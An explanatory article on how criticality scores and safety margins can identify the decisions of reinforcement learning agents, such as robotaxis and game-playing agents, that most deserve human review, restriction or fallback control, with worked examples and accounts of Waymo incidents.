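# Using an agent's safety-critical states to target human oversight, constraints and fallback behaviour

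## What makes a decision safety-critical, and why aim oversight at it

A learned agent, such as the software that drives a robotaxi, can make thousands or even millions of decisions during one task. Most of them hardly affect the outcome, but a few determine it. Those few are safety-critical when they determine whether somebody gets hurt or something gets broken. Researchers in machine learning and robotics have developed ways to find such decisions, often by computing a score for each moment of the agent's activity. They use the score to decide when a person should watch, when a rule should limit the agent's options and when a more cautious controller should take over. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error.

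### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The arcade game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, illustrates the basic terms. At every step the agent observes the *state* of the game (where the ball and the paddles are, and how they are moving) and picks an *action*, such as moving its paddle up or down. The game then moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward* of +1 if it wins a point, −1 if it loses one, and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent receives.

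What counts is reward over the long run. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with a discount on later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Torrey and Taylor (2013) point out in *Teaching on a Budget* that the agent's choice of action in a state matters if, and only if, some of the available actions have higher action values than others.

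A *routine state* is one in which the available choices lead to about the same outcome, and a *critical state* is one in which the choice of action strongly changes the expected outcome. Pong has both. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) point out in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that while the ball is far away, a paddle that moves the wrong way has plenty of time to come back, so the mistake has no consequence. When the ball is about to arrive, the same mistake can lose the point. A *safety-critical state* is a critical state in which the bad outcome is a harm and not only a lower score. By that definition Pong has no safety-critical states, which matters because much of the experimental evidence on critical states comes from video games.

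### Critical, unrecoverable, novel, wrong

In ordinary speech, calling a moment on the road "dangerous" conflates four properties, and a detector built for one of them may miss the others.

A state is critical when the choice of action matters. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicle nearby, the car can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence. If the vehicle directly in front slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down at once. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, liken criticality to a driving instructor warning a pupil about an obstacle without saying whether to brake or steer. The pupil learns that the next choice matters, but not which choice is right or whether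 they were about to make the wrong one.

A state is unrecoverable when no action available to the agent can avoid the harm. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives an example from driving, in which another vehicle swerves abruptly into the car's path and every trajectory the car could follow ends in a collision. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, a concept that *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) credits to Fraichard and Asama. The state is dangerous, but it is not critical with respect to the collision, because every choice leads to one. It may still be critical for how badly people are hurt, if braking softens the impact. To help prevent the collision, a reviewer would have to oversee an earlier decision that could have avoided it, if there was one.

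Unrecoverable states are hard to recognise in real time, because whether a state is recoverable depends on what others do next. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes a test that works only in hindsight, because it needs the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles. Given those paths, the test solves an optimisation problem to find out whether the car had any evasive path left within the limits of tyre friction.

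A situation is novel when it is unlike those the agent has met before. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, where Waymo runs a robotaxi service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars already had a rule to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop. The number of dark signals was unusual, as were the police directing traffic by hand. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so an unfamiliar situation does not necessarily make each decision in it hard.

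Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) raise the converse concern in *ThriftyDAgger*, a method by which a robot asks a human supervisor for help. A robot may know part of a task well and still have little room for error, as when it brings a fork close to somebody's mouth. They call these parts of a task "bottlenecks".

Finally, the agent may be about to choose wrongly. During the 2025/26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported several cases of Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped for children. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one of them. Stopped school buses are common, and the car had halted for this one and could have stayed where it was. It moved off in error, though no crash followed.

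Errors can also be harmless. Hoque and colleagues observe that a robot gripper moving through free space can act quite differently from how its supervisor would with little consequence, but the same discrepancy is serious when the gripper is closing on an object.

A state can even score low on criticality because the agent is about to make a serious mistake. Grushin and colleagues measure criticality by how much reward an agent loses when random actions replace its own for a few steps. If the agent is about to destroy itself through its own bad move, as happens in the shooting game Beamrider, random moves can hardly do worse, so the measured criticality is low just when a correction would help most. Grushin and colleagues hope that the quick estimates used in live operation will still be high there, because the agent learned them from similar situations in which it played better.

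### Why oversight has to be selective

People cannot watch everything. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. They respond when a car sends a request rather than monitoring the cars continuously. Outsiders cannot work out how heavy the assistants' workload is. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that replied to an inquiry by Senator Markey disclosed how often its assistants step in.

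During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent a spike of confirmation requests. A backlog built up, and some of the late replies added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over. Its remedy was to give the cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Asking a person about every unusual junction had been a sensible precaution for a small fleet, but it did not scale. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the general dilemma, in which continuous human monitoring limits how many machines can operate, while removing it leaves unfamiliar failures without a reliable response.

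Targeting oversight also makes sense only if some decisions matter much more than others, as they do in the games researchers have studied. Torrey and Taylor followed a trained Pac-Man agent through a typical episode and saw the importance of its choices peak periodically. Some moves could lose the game or bring a large reward, while others were trivial. In one of Grushin and colleagues' experiments, 47% of the agent's losses fell within the 5% of decisions that their method rated most delicate. When harm is concentrated in a few decisions and the score identifies them, a small amount of oversight can prevent much of that harm. Both conditions need checking for each new agent and task.

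A score of this kind has three main uses while the agent is running:

- **Human review.** A person approves the action, corrects it or takes control.
- **Restriction.** A rule or a second program removes some of the agent's options in the states concerned, with no need for a person at that moment.
- **Fallback.** A simpler or safer controller takes over, as when a robotaxi pulls over and stops.

The effect of a false alarm depends on how the scores are used. An unnecessary call for human help takes up a person's time, while an unnecessary fallback wastes only the machine's time, unless the fallback is itself a hazard, such as a car stopping in a busy lane. Missing a safety-critical state is a serious problem in every use. Engineers can also use the scores after a task has failed, to find the few decisions in a very long record that caused the failure.

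### What a review is worth

Whether a particular decision deserves a person's attention depends on more than how critical the state is. A simple formula sets out what else counts:

benefit of a review = chance that the agent errs × loss if it errs × chance that the reviewer corrects the error − cost of the review

A criticality score helps estimate how large the loss from an error would be, and novelty is an imperfect sign of how likely an error is. Review is worth nothing in an unrecoverable state, however large the loss, because there is no chance of correction.

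Take two invented states, with loss in arbitrary units and a reviewer who corrects 80% of errors.

| | Chance of error | Loss if the agent errs | Chance of correction | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, more critical | 0.001 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| State B, less critical | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

State A is ten times as critical as state B, but reviewing it prevents only a twentieth as much expected loss. If we subtract 0.5 units for the effort of a review, reviewing B gives a net gain of 1.1 and reviewing A a net loss of 0.42. The two reviews would be equally worthwhile if the agent erred in A once in 50 times instead of once in 1,000, or if the loss in A were 2,000. A loss that large is plausible when someone could die, so criticality still matters. But states should not be ranked by criticality alone when the agent's reliability varies a great deal between them.

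Torrey and Taylor ran something close to this comparison, with programs in both roles. A trained Pac-Man agent could give advice 1,000 times to an agent that was still learning, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the advice for states in which the choice mattered mostly worked slightly better than using it all at the start. Having the learner announce its next move and correcting only the mistakes worked better still, because otherwise some of the advice was used on moves the learner would have got right anyway.

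When the pupil did not announce its moves, the teacher could try to predict them. When teacher and pupil had the same design, the predictions were right 79% to 86% of the time, and advice that used them beat advice based on importance alone. In a second task, Mountain Car, the predictions were right only about half the time and that advantage disappeared. An estimate of where the agent will err therefore has to be fairly accurate to help. The experiments measured how fast the pupil learned, not harm, and the teacher was a program that did not have the lapses a human reviewer would.

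Human reviewers do make mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and the Austin case is an example. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, and Waymo says its cars can reject the advice they get, but the request did reach a person at the right moment and the answer was wrong.

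The formula above leaves out the damage done when a review turns a right choice into a wrong one. If an agent is already very reliable, a reviewer has to be even more reliable to be useful. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example wrongly overturns one correct choice in 1,000, and each of these mistakes causes the same loss as an error by the agent. In state A, they add about 0.1 units of expected loss per review, more than the 0.08 that the review averts, so reviewing A makes matters worse even before counting the reviewer's time. In state B, they add 0.008, which is negligible.

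Reviewing a decision also takes up more of a supervisor's time than the minutes spent looking at it. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a supervisor as the number of switches to human control, multiplied by the sum of the delay in switching and the length of the intervention. If switching takes 20 time steps and the correction takes 5, ten interventions take 250 steps, 200 of them spent switching. When switching takes up most of the time, it makes sense to limit the number of requests, so their method starts from an *intervention budget*, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help.

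*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which covers language-model agents, warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can lower the quality of review. Asking a reviewer to approve a trivial decision may therefore make them less likely to catch an error in a later one.

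## Scores for how much the choice of action matters

If people can review only a few decisions, a program has to select those decisions before the agent acts. It usually does this with a *criticality score*, a quick estimate of how critical a state is, and a threshold above which the state counts as critical. Some scores use only numbers the agent already produces, either its action values or its policy's probability of picking each action. Others require a second neural network or labels from people. Two scores can rank the same pair of states in opposite orders, usually because they compare the agent's best action with different alternatives.

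### Scores from action values

The simplest score subtracts the lowest action value from the highest, over all the actions available in the state:

best minus worst = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Torrey and Taylor used it to decide when their Pac-Man teacher should give its limited advice. They credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it in a 1996 thesis to estimate how confident a learner was. Clouse took the action values from the learner, while Torrey and Taylor took them from the fully trained teacher. This difference matters for oversight because an agent that has not yet learned what its actions lead to may give them all similar values. The score will then be low even in states where the agent badly needs help.

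This formula can make a state look critical just because one absurd action is available. As *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out, it pessimistically assumes that the pupil will take the worst action. The score is also in units of reward, so a threshold that suits one agent may not suit another. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the thresholds that worked best ranged from 20 to 250, depending on the pairing of teacher and pupil.

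They tried ten thresholds per teacher and reported the best one. This slightly favours the method over early advice, which means giving all the advice at the start and has no threshold to tune. The method's small advantage over early advice was statistically significant in eight of the ten pairings (four of six in Pac-Man, all four in Mountain Car).

Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average of all the actions:

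best minus average = max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a)

Here |A| is the number of actions. The score estimates how much worse a random action would be than the best one. A single extreme action affects this score less than it affects best minus worst, because it is averaged with the other actions. The formula needs a finite list of actions, so for a control such as a steering wheel, the designer first has to divide the range of positions into steps.

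*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes two driving situations in which this score is a poor indicator of danger. In one, a car follows another at a safe distance with cars in the lanes on both sides. Changing lanes or accelerating would cause a crash, so the average action is terrible and the score is high, even though the situation is not dangerous. In the other, a collision is unavoidable, so all actions are about equally bad and the score is low.

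The boxed-in car is in a critical state and the car about to crash is in an unrecoverable one, so neither result is an error in the formula.

Spielberg and Azaria defined criticality as a number between 0 and 1, proportional to the variance of the action values across the available actions. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a formula that an agent can compute as it goes along:

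criticality = variance of Q(s, a) across actions ÷ largest such variance met so far

Dividing by the largest variance removes the units, which makes thresholds easier to reuse. It also makes every score depend on the most extreme state the agent has met, so a single outlier with a huge variance pushes all the other scores towards zero.

The score was tested for its effect on how fast an agent learns. A learning agent updates its estimate for a state from what happens some number of steps later. The algorithm chooses that number by adding up the criticality of the states that follow and stopping when the total reaches 1. An experiment in Pong compared the variance score with a hand-written rule that gives 0 when the ball is moving away from the agent and rises steadily to 1 as the ball approaches.

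With the handwritten rule, the agent matched the game's built-in opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as a standard algorithm. With the variance score, it did only slightly better than a method that ignores criticality. The variance was lower when the ball was moving away, as it should be, but the scores varied less than the rule's. These results are averages over five runs, and learning speed only indirectly measures whether a score finds the right states. Still, the automatic score did worse than the handwritten rule in a game where a person can easily tell which moments matter.

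### The alternatives behind a score

A fresh pair of invented states shows how far the choice of score can matter. In each state the agent has three actions. The last row of the table gives the loss to expect if the policy simply carries on as it is:

loss from the policy's own choices = max Q(s, a) − Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s.

| | State A | State B |
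|---|---|---|
| Action values | 10, 9, −80 | 10, −20, −20 |
| Policy's probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| Best minus worst | 90 | 30 |
| Best minus average | 30.3 | 20 |
| Variance across actions | 1,780 | 200 |
| Loss from the policy's own choices | 0.5 | 9 |

All three of the scores above rank state A ahead of state B because A contains a disastrous action. But the policy never takes that action. It splits its choices evenly between two actions that differ by one point, so it loses half a point on average. In state B no action is as bad as −80, but three times in ten the policy picks an action 30 points worse than the best one, so it loses nine points on average. If the agent behaves as it was trained to, a reviewer can prevent 18 times as much loss in B as in A.

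Every score of this kind depends on an assumption about which actions the agent might take. Best minus worst assumes that it might take the worst possible action. Best minus average and variance treat all actions as equally likely. The last row uses how likely the policy is to take each action. The right assumption depends on what the reviewer is guarding against. A deserves the attention if the concern is a fault in the controls, which could produce any action, and B does if the concern is the agent's ordinary mistakes.

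The score in the last row needs action values from a source more accurate than the agent's own estimates, such as a more experienced agent or a simulation. When a policy makes a mistake, its own action values are often mistaken in the same way, so the calculated loss is close to zero. In B, for example, an agent that knew its second action was worth −20 would seldom take it.

Spielberg and Azaria encountered the problem of alternatives when considering a car on a straight, empty road. If criticality is the value of the best action minus that of the worst, this seemingly routine state is critical, because a driver who suddenly turns the wheel sharply to one side may hit a wall. Nearly every other moment of driving is critical by the same measure.

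A score that subtracts the average action value from the best one depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose that staying on the road is worth 10 and hitting the wall is worth −80. If the list has twenty actions, such as small changes of speed and direction, and only one of them hits the wall, the score is 4.5. If the list for the same stretch of road has only "straight on", "hard left" and "hard right", and both turns hit the wall, the score is 60.

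In their 2022 paper, they proposed weighting the variance by the probability that the agent takes each action, so that plausible actions count for more, but they left testing this to later work. For the two states in the table, the weighted variance is 0.25 for A and 189 for B, which reverses the ranking.

The weighting makes criticality depend on both the state and the policy. In Spielberg and Azaria's example, a chance at a three-point shot in basketball matters less to a novice, who will probably miss, than to a professional. Developers who use the scores for oversight therefore have to recompute them each time they retrain the agent, because the earlier list of critical states may be out of date.

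### Scores from the policy's probabilities

Some agents never learn action values. Their policy produces only a probability for each action, and a score has to make do with that. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the gap between the most and the least likely action:

spread = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

The reasoning is that if a well-trained agent is equally happy with every action, any of them will do, and if it strongly prefers one, it probably has a reason. For agents that do have action values, Lin and colleagues first convert the values into probabilities, with a formula known as softmax:

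p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T)

T, the temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best action, and the paper sets it to 1. The score always lies between 0 and 1, which is convenient, but the temperature can change which state ranks first. With T = 1, state A from the table scores 0.73 and state B almost exactly 1. With T = 100, A scores 0.25 and B 0.10. At a low temperature, any gap of more than a few points pushes the score close to its maximum, so a small loss and a catastrophe get nearly the same score.

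Huang and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

A policy's entropy in a state is zero when it always picks the same action there and highest when all actions are equally likely. A state counts as critical when this entropy falls below a threshold. This would not work for most agents, because ordinary training does not reward an agent for varying its actions. The agent may settle on one action in every state, even where any action would do, and every state would then be flagged as critical.

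Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method called soft actor-critic, which pays the agent for acting randomly. It maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ [rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ))]

over all steps t, where rₜ is the ordinary reward and α sets how much the randomness is worth. An agent trained in this way gives up randomness only when it would cost more reward than the bonus is worth. When the agent does insist on one action, that is evidence that the choice matters.

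Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found best minus average more reliable than entropy. A policy can sometimes earn the bonus without varying its behaviour. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command beyond full lock as full lock, the policy can have high entropy by spreading its choices over many such commands, even though the car does the same thing every time.

### Why high entropy can also mean critical

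Researchers have found the opposite pattern in agents built on language models. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer factual questions by searching the web and reading what they find. Each action is a piece of text, such as a search query or a summary of a page. To measure how critical a state was, they had the model write its next action several times, let it finish the task from each version by always making its most likely choice, and took the standard deviation of the final rewards.

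They did this for 294 states from 70 tasks. In more than half the states, the choice of action barely affected the result. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a standard deviation of 0.4 means the agent succeeds with about 80% of its possible next actions and fails with the rest, or the reverse. States before a search or before opening a web page tended to be more critical than states before reading or answering, and the first few steps mattered more than later ones.

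Measuring criticality like this is slow, so Shen and colleagues looked for a substitute and chose high entropy. There are too many possible texts to list, so they estimate the entropy from a sample of N actions:

H ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(Yᵢ|s)

where each Yᵢ is a sampled action. They average the log-probability over the words and word fragments in each action, so that long texts do not score higher merely for being long.

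Critical states had higher entropy (p = 0.002, Cliff's delta = 0.42). This effect size means that a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality state about 71% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but an alarm based on entropy would miss a good many critical states. The p-value may also be somewhat too low, since several states came from each task and were probably not independent.

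The reversal comes partly from training. Huang and colleagues' agents received a bonus for randomness, so they learned to favour one action strongly only when this gained more reward than the bonus they lost. A language model's training gives it no similar incentive to vary its actions when the next step is obvious. It spreads its probability over several actions when it is uncertain which is best, and some of those are likely to be worse than others.

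Huang and colleagues define criticality by what would happen if the agent acted randomly, while Shen and colleagues define it by what would happen if the agent chose again in its usual way. If a car always brakes for a pedestrian, the state is critical by Huang and colleagues' definition because random actions would be disastrous. By Shen and colleagues' definition, its criticality is zero because choosing again always leads to braking. It is also zero for a car that never brakes for pedestrians. An agent that always makes the same mistake has low entropy and therefore no critical decisions by this measure.

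High entropy can mislead in the other direction. In the table's state A, the policy is undecided between two actions of nearly equal value, so its entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.61 in B. A high-entropy rule therefore puts A first. But entropy is meant to stand in for the standard deviation that results from the policy's own choices, which is 0.5 in A and 13.7 in B.

Shen and colleagues also tested the score indirectly, by having a model try extra actions in high-entropy states during training. The trained agents averaged 58.4 on a standard measure of how well answers match the reference answers, against 56.2 when the states were chosen at random. This comparison is fair and suggests that entropy carries useful information. But all the tasks were question answering, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

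Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, apply a similar idea to robots. Their robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. The method samples several candidate sequences, looks at how the network represents each of them internally (as a list of d numbers), and measures how much those representations differ:

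u = (1/d) Σⱼ Var(zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the j-th number in the representation, and the variance is taken across the candidates. The candidates are nearly the same when the arm moves through free space, so u is low, but they diverge just before the arm grasps or places something.

Park and colleagues report that the score correlates with a measure of criticality from simulated rollouts, in which the robot carries on from a given state. They used the score to train a *verifier*, a small network that picks the best of several candidate movements, giving more weight in training to high-scoring states. Across simulations and tests on a real robot arm, the method raised task success by up to 13.6% over executing a single sampled movement and by up to 3.4% over the best competing method. The smaller figure is more relevant, since much of the larger gain could come from having several candidates to pick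 from.

Disagreement between candidate actions is still only a proxy for a difference in outcome. Two very different routes around a cup may both be safe. The cup may also slip with one grip but not with another that is almost identical. Park and colleagues also rescale the scores within each attempt at a task, so that a state counts as critical relative to the rest of that attempt. This works for weighting training data, but a gate that used the rescaled scores would trigger requests for help even during an attempt in which nothing was at stake.

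### Scores learned by experiment or from people

A second network can learn, by trial and error, in which states the agent's choices make a difference, so a score does not have to come from a formula. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) draws on several earlier methods of finding the steps that contribute most to an agent's final reward, including EDGE (Guo and colleagues, 2021), and builds most directly on StateMask (2023).

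StateMask trains what its designers call a mask network. At each step the network looks at the state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual, and if it outputs 1, a random action replaces the agent's own. Training adjusts the network to keep the total reward as close as possible to what the agent earns undisturbed:

minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η(π) is the agent's expected total reward and η(π̄) is its expected reward with the random actions mixed in. The network thus learns where random actions do no harm. The importance of a state is the probability that the network leaves the agent alone there.

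The mask network learns from the combined effect of all its interventions. This is an advantage over scores based on one action at a time, because an agent may recover easily from one random move but not from ten in a row. However, someone has to train a mask network for each agent, in a simulator where mistakes do no harm.

Cheng and colleagues simplified the training. If random actions are never better on average than the agent's own, replacing the agent's actions with random ones can only lower its reward, so it is enough to train the network to maximise the reward the agent gets with those replacements. That objective alone would teach the network never to replace an action, so they added a small bonus, α, for each replacement. In the simplest case, where the replacements do not affect one another, the network should replace an action wherever the expected loss of reward is smaller than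 α. The change cut training time by 16.8% on average.

The assumption about random actions fails when the agent is about to make a serious mistake, as with the self-destructive agent in Beamrider. A random action would then increase the reward, so training rewards the simplified network for intervening, and the state gets a low importance score. StateMask's original formula is less prone to this error because it penalises any change in reward, including an increase.

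Cheng and colleagues tested whether the critical states their method found were useful by resuming the agents' training from a mixture of ordinary starting points and either those states or randomly chosen ones. The benefit of using critical states varied considerably between tasks. In a driving simulation, the agent's reward rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with critical states and to only 11.7 with random ones. In a network-defence exercise, it improved from −23.6 to −20.0 with critical states and fell to −25.9 with random ones. For a simulated hopping robot, the two results (3,664 and 3,649) were too close to tell apart.

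People can also supply the scores. Du and Driggs-Campbell had people label moments from simulated motorway driving as dangerous or not, and trained a network to predict the labels. The network's input included the car's own action, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and what the eight closest vehicles were about to do. A simulator can provide those upcoming actions, but a real car would have to guess them. The network also estimated how uncertain its predictions were, so that the method could use the distance to the vehicle in front instead when a prediction was doubtful.

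They used the labels to search for crashes that reveal flaws in a driving agent. To judge the crashes independently of the labels, they measured the share of moments before each crash that broke a published set of mathematical rules for safe driving. In one of two test scenarios, the median share rose from 21% when distance alone guided the search to 32% with the learned labels. The best-minus-average score improved only slightly on distance.

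However, the labels mark danger whether or not the car can still avoid it, so they include unavoidable collisions, which the best-minus-average score leaves out. This makes the labels better suited to finding failures than to deciding when to call for human help.

### Testing a score by disturbing the agent

The most direct test of a score is to disturb the agent at the steps it selects and measure the loss of reward. Lin and colleagues found that, averaged over five Atari games, disturbing the agent at about 25% of the steps, chosen by the spread of its action probabilities, reduced reward as much as disturbing it at every step. The result supports the idea that a minority of decisions largely determines the reward. Disturbing a random 25% of steps for comparison would make the test stricter, because if a few errors can lose a game, disturbing almost any quarter of the steps might do similar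 damage.

Cheng and colleagues use a measure that allows for the number of steps disturbed. They find the stretch of an episode with the highest average importance, replace the agent's actions there with random ones, and let the agent finish the episode normally. The result is a fidelity score:

fidelity = log(d/d_max) − log(l/L)

where d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest change possible, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the episode. If a tenth of the steps accounts for a tenth of the possible change, fidelity is zero. If it accounts for half, fidelity is log 5, or about 1.6. Cheng and colleagues ran the test on 500 episodes, with the share of steps marked as important set at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and found that their simplified network did about as well as StateMask.

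The test is partly circular for a mask network, because the network learned its scores from random actions. A good result shows that the training worked, but not that the states matter for the mistakes the agent actually makes.

The same limitation applies to any test that uses random actions, including Grushin and colleagues' measurements of criticality. Replacing the policy's choice with a random one loses 29.8 points on average in state A from the table and 11 in state B. The test would therefore confirm that A is the more critical state, even though the policy itself loses almost nothing there. Drawing the replacement actions from the policy, as Shen and colleagues do, would rank B first, but it would miss any action that the policy takes only after something goes wrong.

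## Testing the scores by simulation, and safety margins

Disturbing an agent only at its highest-scoring steps shows whether those steps matter, but it cannot reveal a critical state that received a low score. Missing a critical state is worse for oversight than flagging an unimportant one, because nobody will be watching when the missed state occurs. Finding these states requires measuring criticality independently of the score, at low-scoring steps as well as high-scoring ones.

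Grushin and colleagues devised a method for converting a fast score into a *safety margin*, roughly the number of mistakes in a row that the agent can safely make. A supervisor can understand a margin of two mistakes more easily than a score of 6. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), originally written for a 2023 conference, describes the method in two pages. Their longer paper supplies the mathematics and further tests.

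### Measuring true criticality

*True criticality* is the drop in expected return when random actions replace the agent's own for n consecutive steps, starting at step t:

c(t, n) = E[return following the policy] − E[return with random actions at steps t to t + n − 1]

After the n random steps, the policy takes over again. Each random action comes from the full list of actions with equal probability, so it sometimes matches the policy's choice. The result is in units of reward, which someone who knows the task can interpret directly.

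An exact calculation is usually out of reach. With six actions and 16 random steps, there are about 2.8 trillion possible sequences. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate true criticality by repeated simulation:

1. Run the game up to step t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent play on normally and add up the discounted reward.
3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, let the agent play on, and add up the reward again. Repeat this many times.
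4. Subtract the average of the disturbed runs from the undisturbed one.

The runs do not have to continue to the end of the game, because discounting makes distant rewards count for little. If the disturbance affects rewards evenly over time, the share of its discounted effect that falls after h steps is γʰ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and an acceptable error of 1%, 0.99ʰ must be at most 0.01, so the runs need 459 steps. If the effect is uneven, runs of this length could miss much of it, such as a single large loss 500 steps after the disturbance.

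The number of repetitions depends on how much the results vary. Grushin and colleagues run at least ten trials and continue until they are 95% confident that the average is within 0.2 reward units of the true value. That takes roughly 100 trials if the results have a standard deviation of 1, and nearly 900 if it is 3.

### From a fast score to a safety margin

Simulating hundreds of futures for each decision is far too slow for live operation, so the simulations are run in advance to calibrate a fast score. Grushin and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, APE-X and A3C. APE-X learns action values, so its score was the highest value minus the lowest. A3C produces a probability for each action, so its score was the largest log probability minus the smallest. An A3C score of 5 means that the policy is about 150 times as likely to choose its most probable action as its least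 probable one.

For each combination of game and algorithm, they ran 1,000 episodes and picked one moment from each. In half the episodes they picked the moment at random. Most moments in ordinary play have low scores, so in the other half they covered the rest of the range by picking the moment whose score was furthest from those already collected. At each chosen moment they measured true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

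For each of those six numbers, they smoothed the data into a density plot of true criticality against the fast score and drew a curve along the 95th percentile. At any given score, 95% of moments should have a true criticality on or below the curve. Where the curve fell as the score rose, they held it at its previous peak so that a higher score never implied less danger.

The tolerance, ζ, is the largest expected loss that the agent's user will accept. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions, n, for which the curves for n and all smaller numbers stay at or below ζ.

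An example with invented numbers shows the steps. At some moment an agent has a fast score of 6. Left alone, it earns a discounted return of 7.0. With four random actions first, it earns 6.4 on average, so the true criticality for n = 4 is 0.6. Other moments with scores near 6 give other values, and 95% of those values are no higher than 0.9. That figure goes into the second row of this table, which lists the (equally invented) 95th percentiles:

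| Fast score | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the margin at a score of 6 is one random action, because two could cause a loss of 0.6. With a tolerance of 1.0, the margin is four. At a score of 9, the margin is zero with a tolerance of 0.5 and one with a tolerance of 1.0. In live operation, the agent only has to compute its fast score and look up the margin. Collecting the data for two games and two algorithms took about a week on one desktop computer.

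If a score misses many critical states, those states raise the percentile curve at low scores, and the margins shrink. The user then gets too many alarms rather than false reassurance, provided that the sample includes enough of the missed states.

Even with the 95% figure, the expected loss may exceed the tolerance at one moment in twenty. True criticality is also an average, so it can hide a rare disaster. If one random sequence in 100 destroys something worth 40 units and the other 99 do no harm, true criticality is 0.4, which is within a tolerance of 0.5. For harms of that kind, the tolerance would have to be much lower.

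### How well the margins held up in Pong and Beamrider

The Pong agents were nearly perfect, winning by 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. In Beamrider, where the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships, the agents scored about 7,000 points, an intermediate level of skill.

For the A3C agent in Beamrider, the link between fast score and true criticality was noisy but visible. A single random action did little damage unless the score was above 5, while 16 in a row usually did noticeable damage even at a score of 1. In Pong the relationship was more erratic. The A3C agent's score understated the importance of situations in the range from 4 to 8 even though the agent hardly ever lost a point, so an agent that plays well can still have inaccurate scores.

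In Pong, 16 random actions often hurt the APE-X agent's score more than 32 did. Grushin and colleagues found that a burst of random moves could disrupt the agent's play long enough for it to lose a second point after the burst had ended, and in some cases this was more likely after the shorter burst. Because of reversals like this, a margin has to pass the test for every smaller n. The researchers tested only powers of two, so they would have missed a reversal at three or five random actions.

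They checked the percentile curves by building them from 800 of the moments, minus the 5% with the highest scores, and testing them on the other 200. Across the 24 combinations of game, algorithm and number of random actions, true criticality was on or below the curve between 93% and 100% of the time. The intended figure was 95%, and with 200 test moments, chance can easily produce a deviation of three percentage points, so the curves passed.

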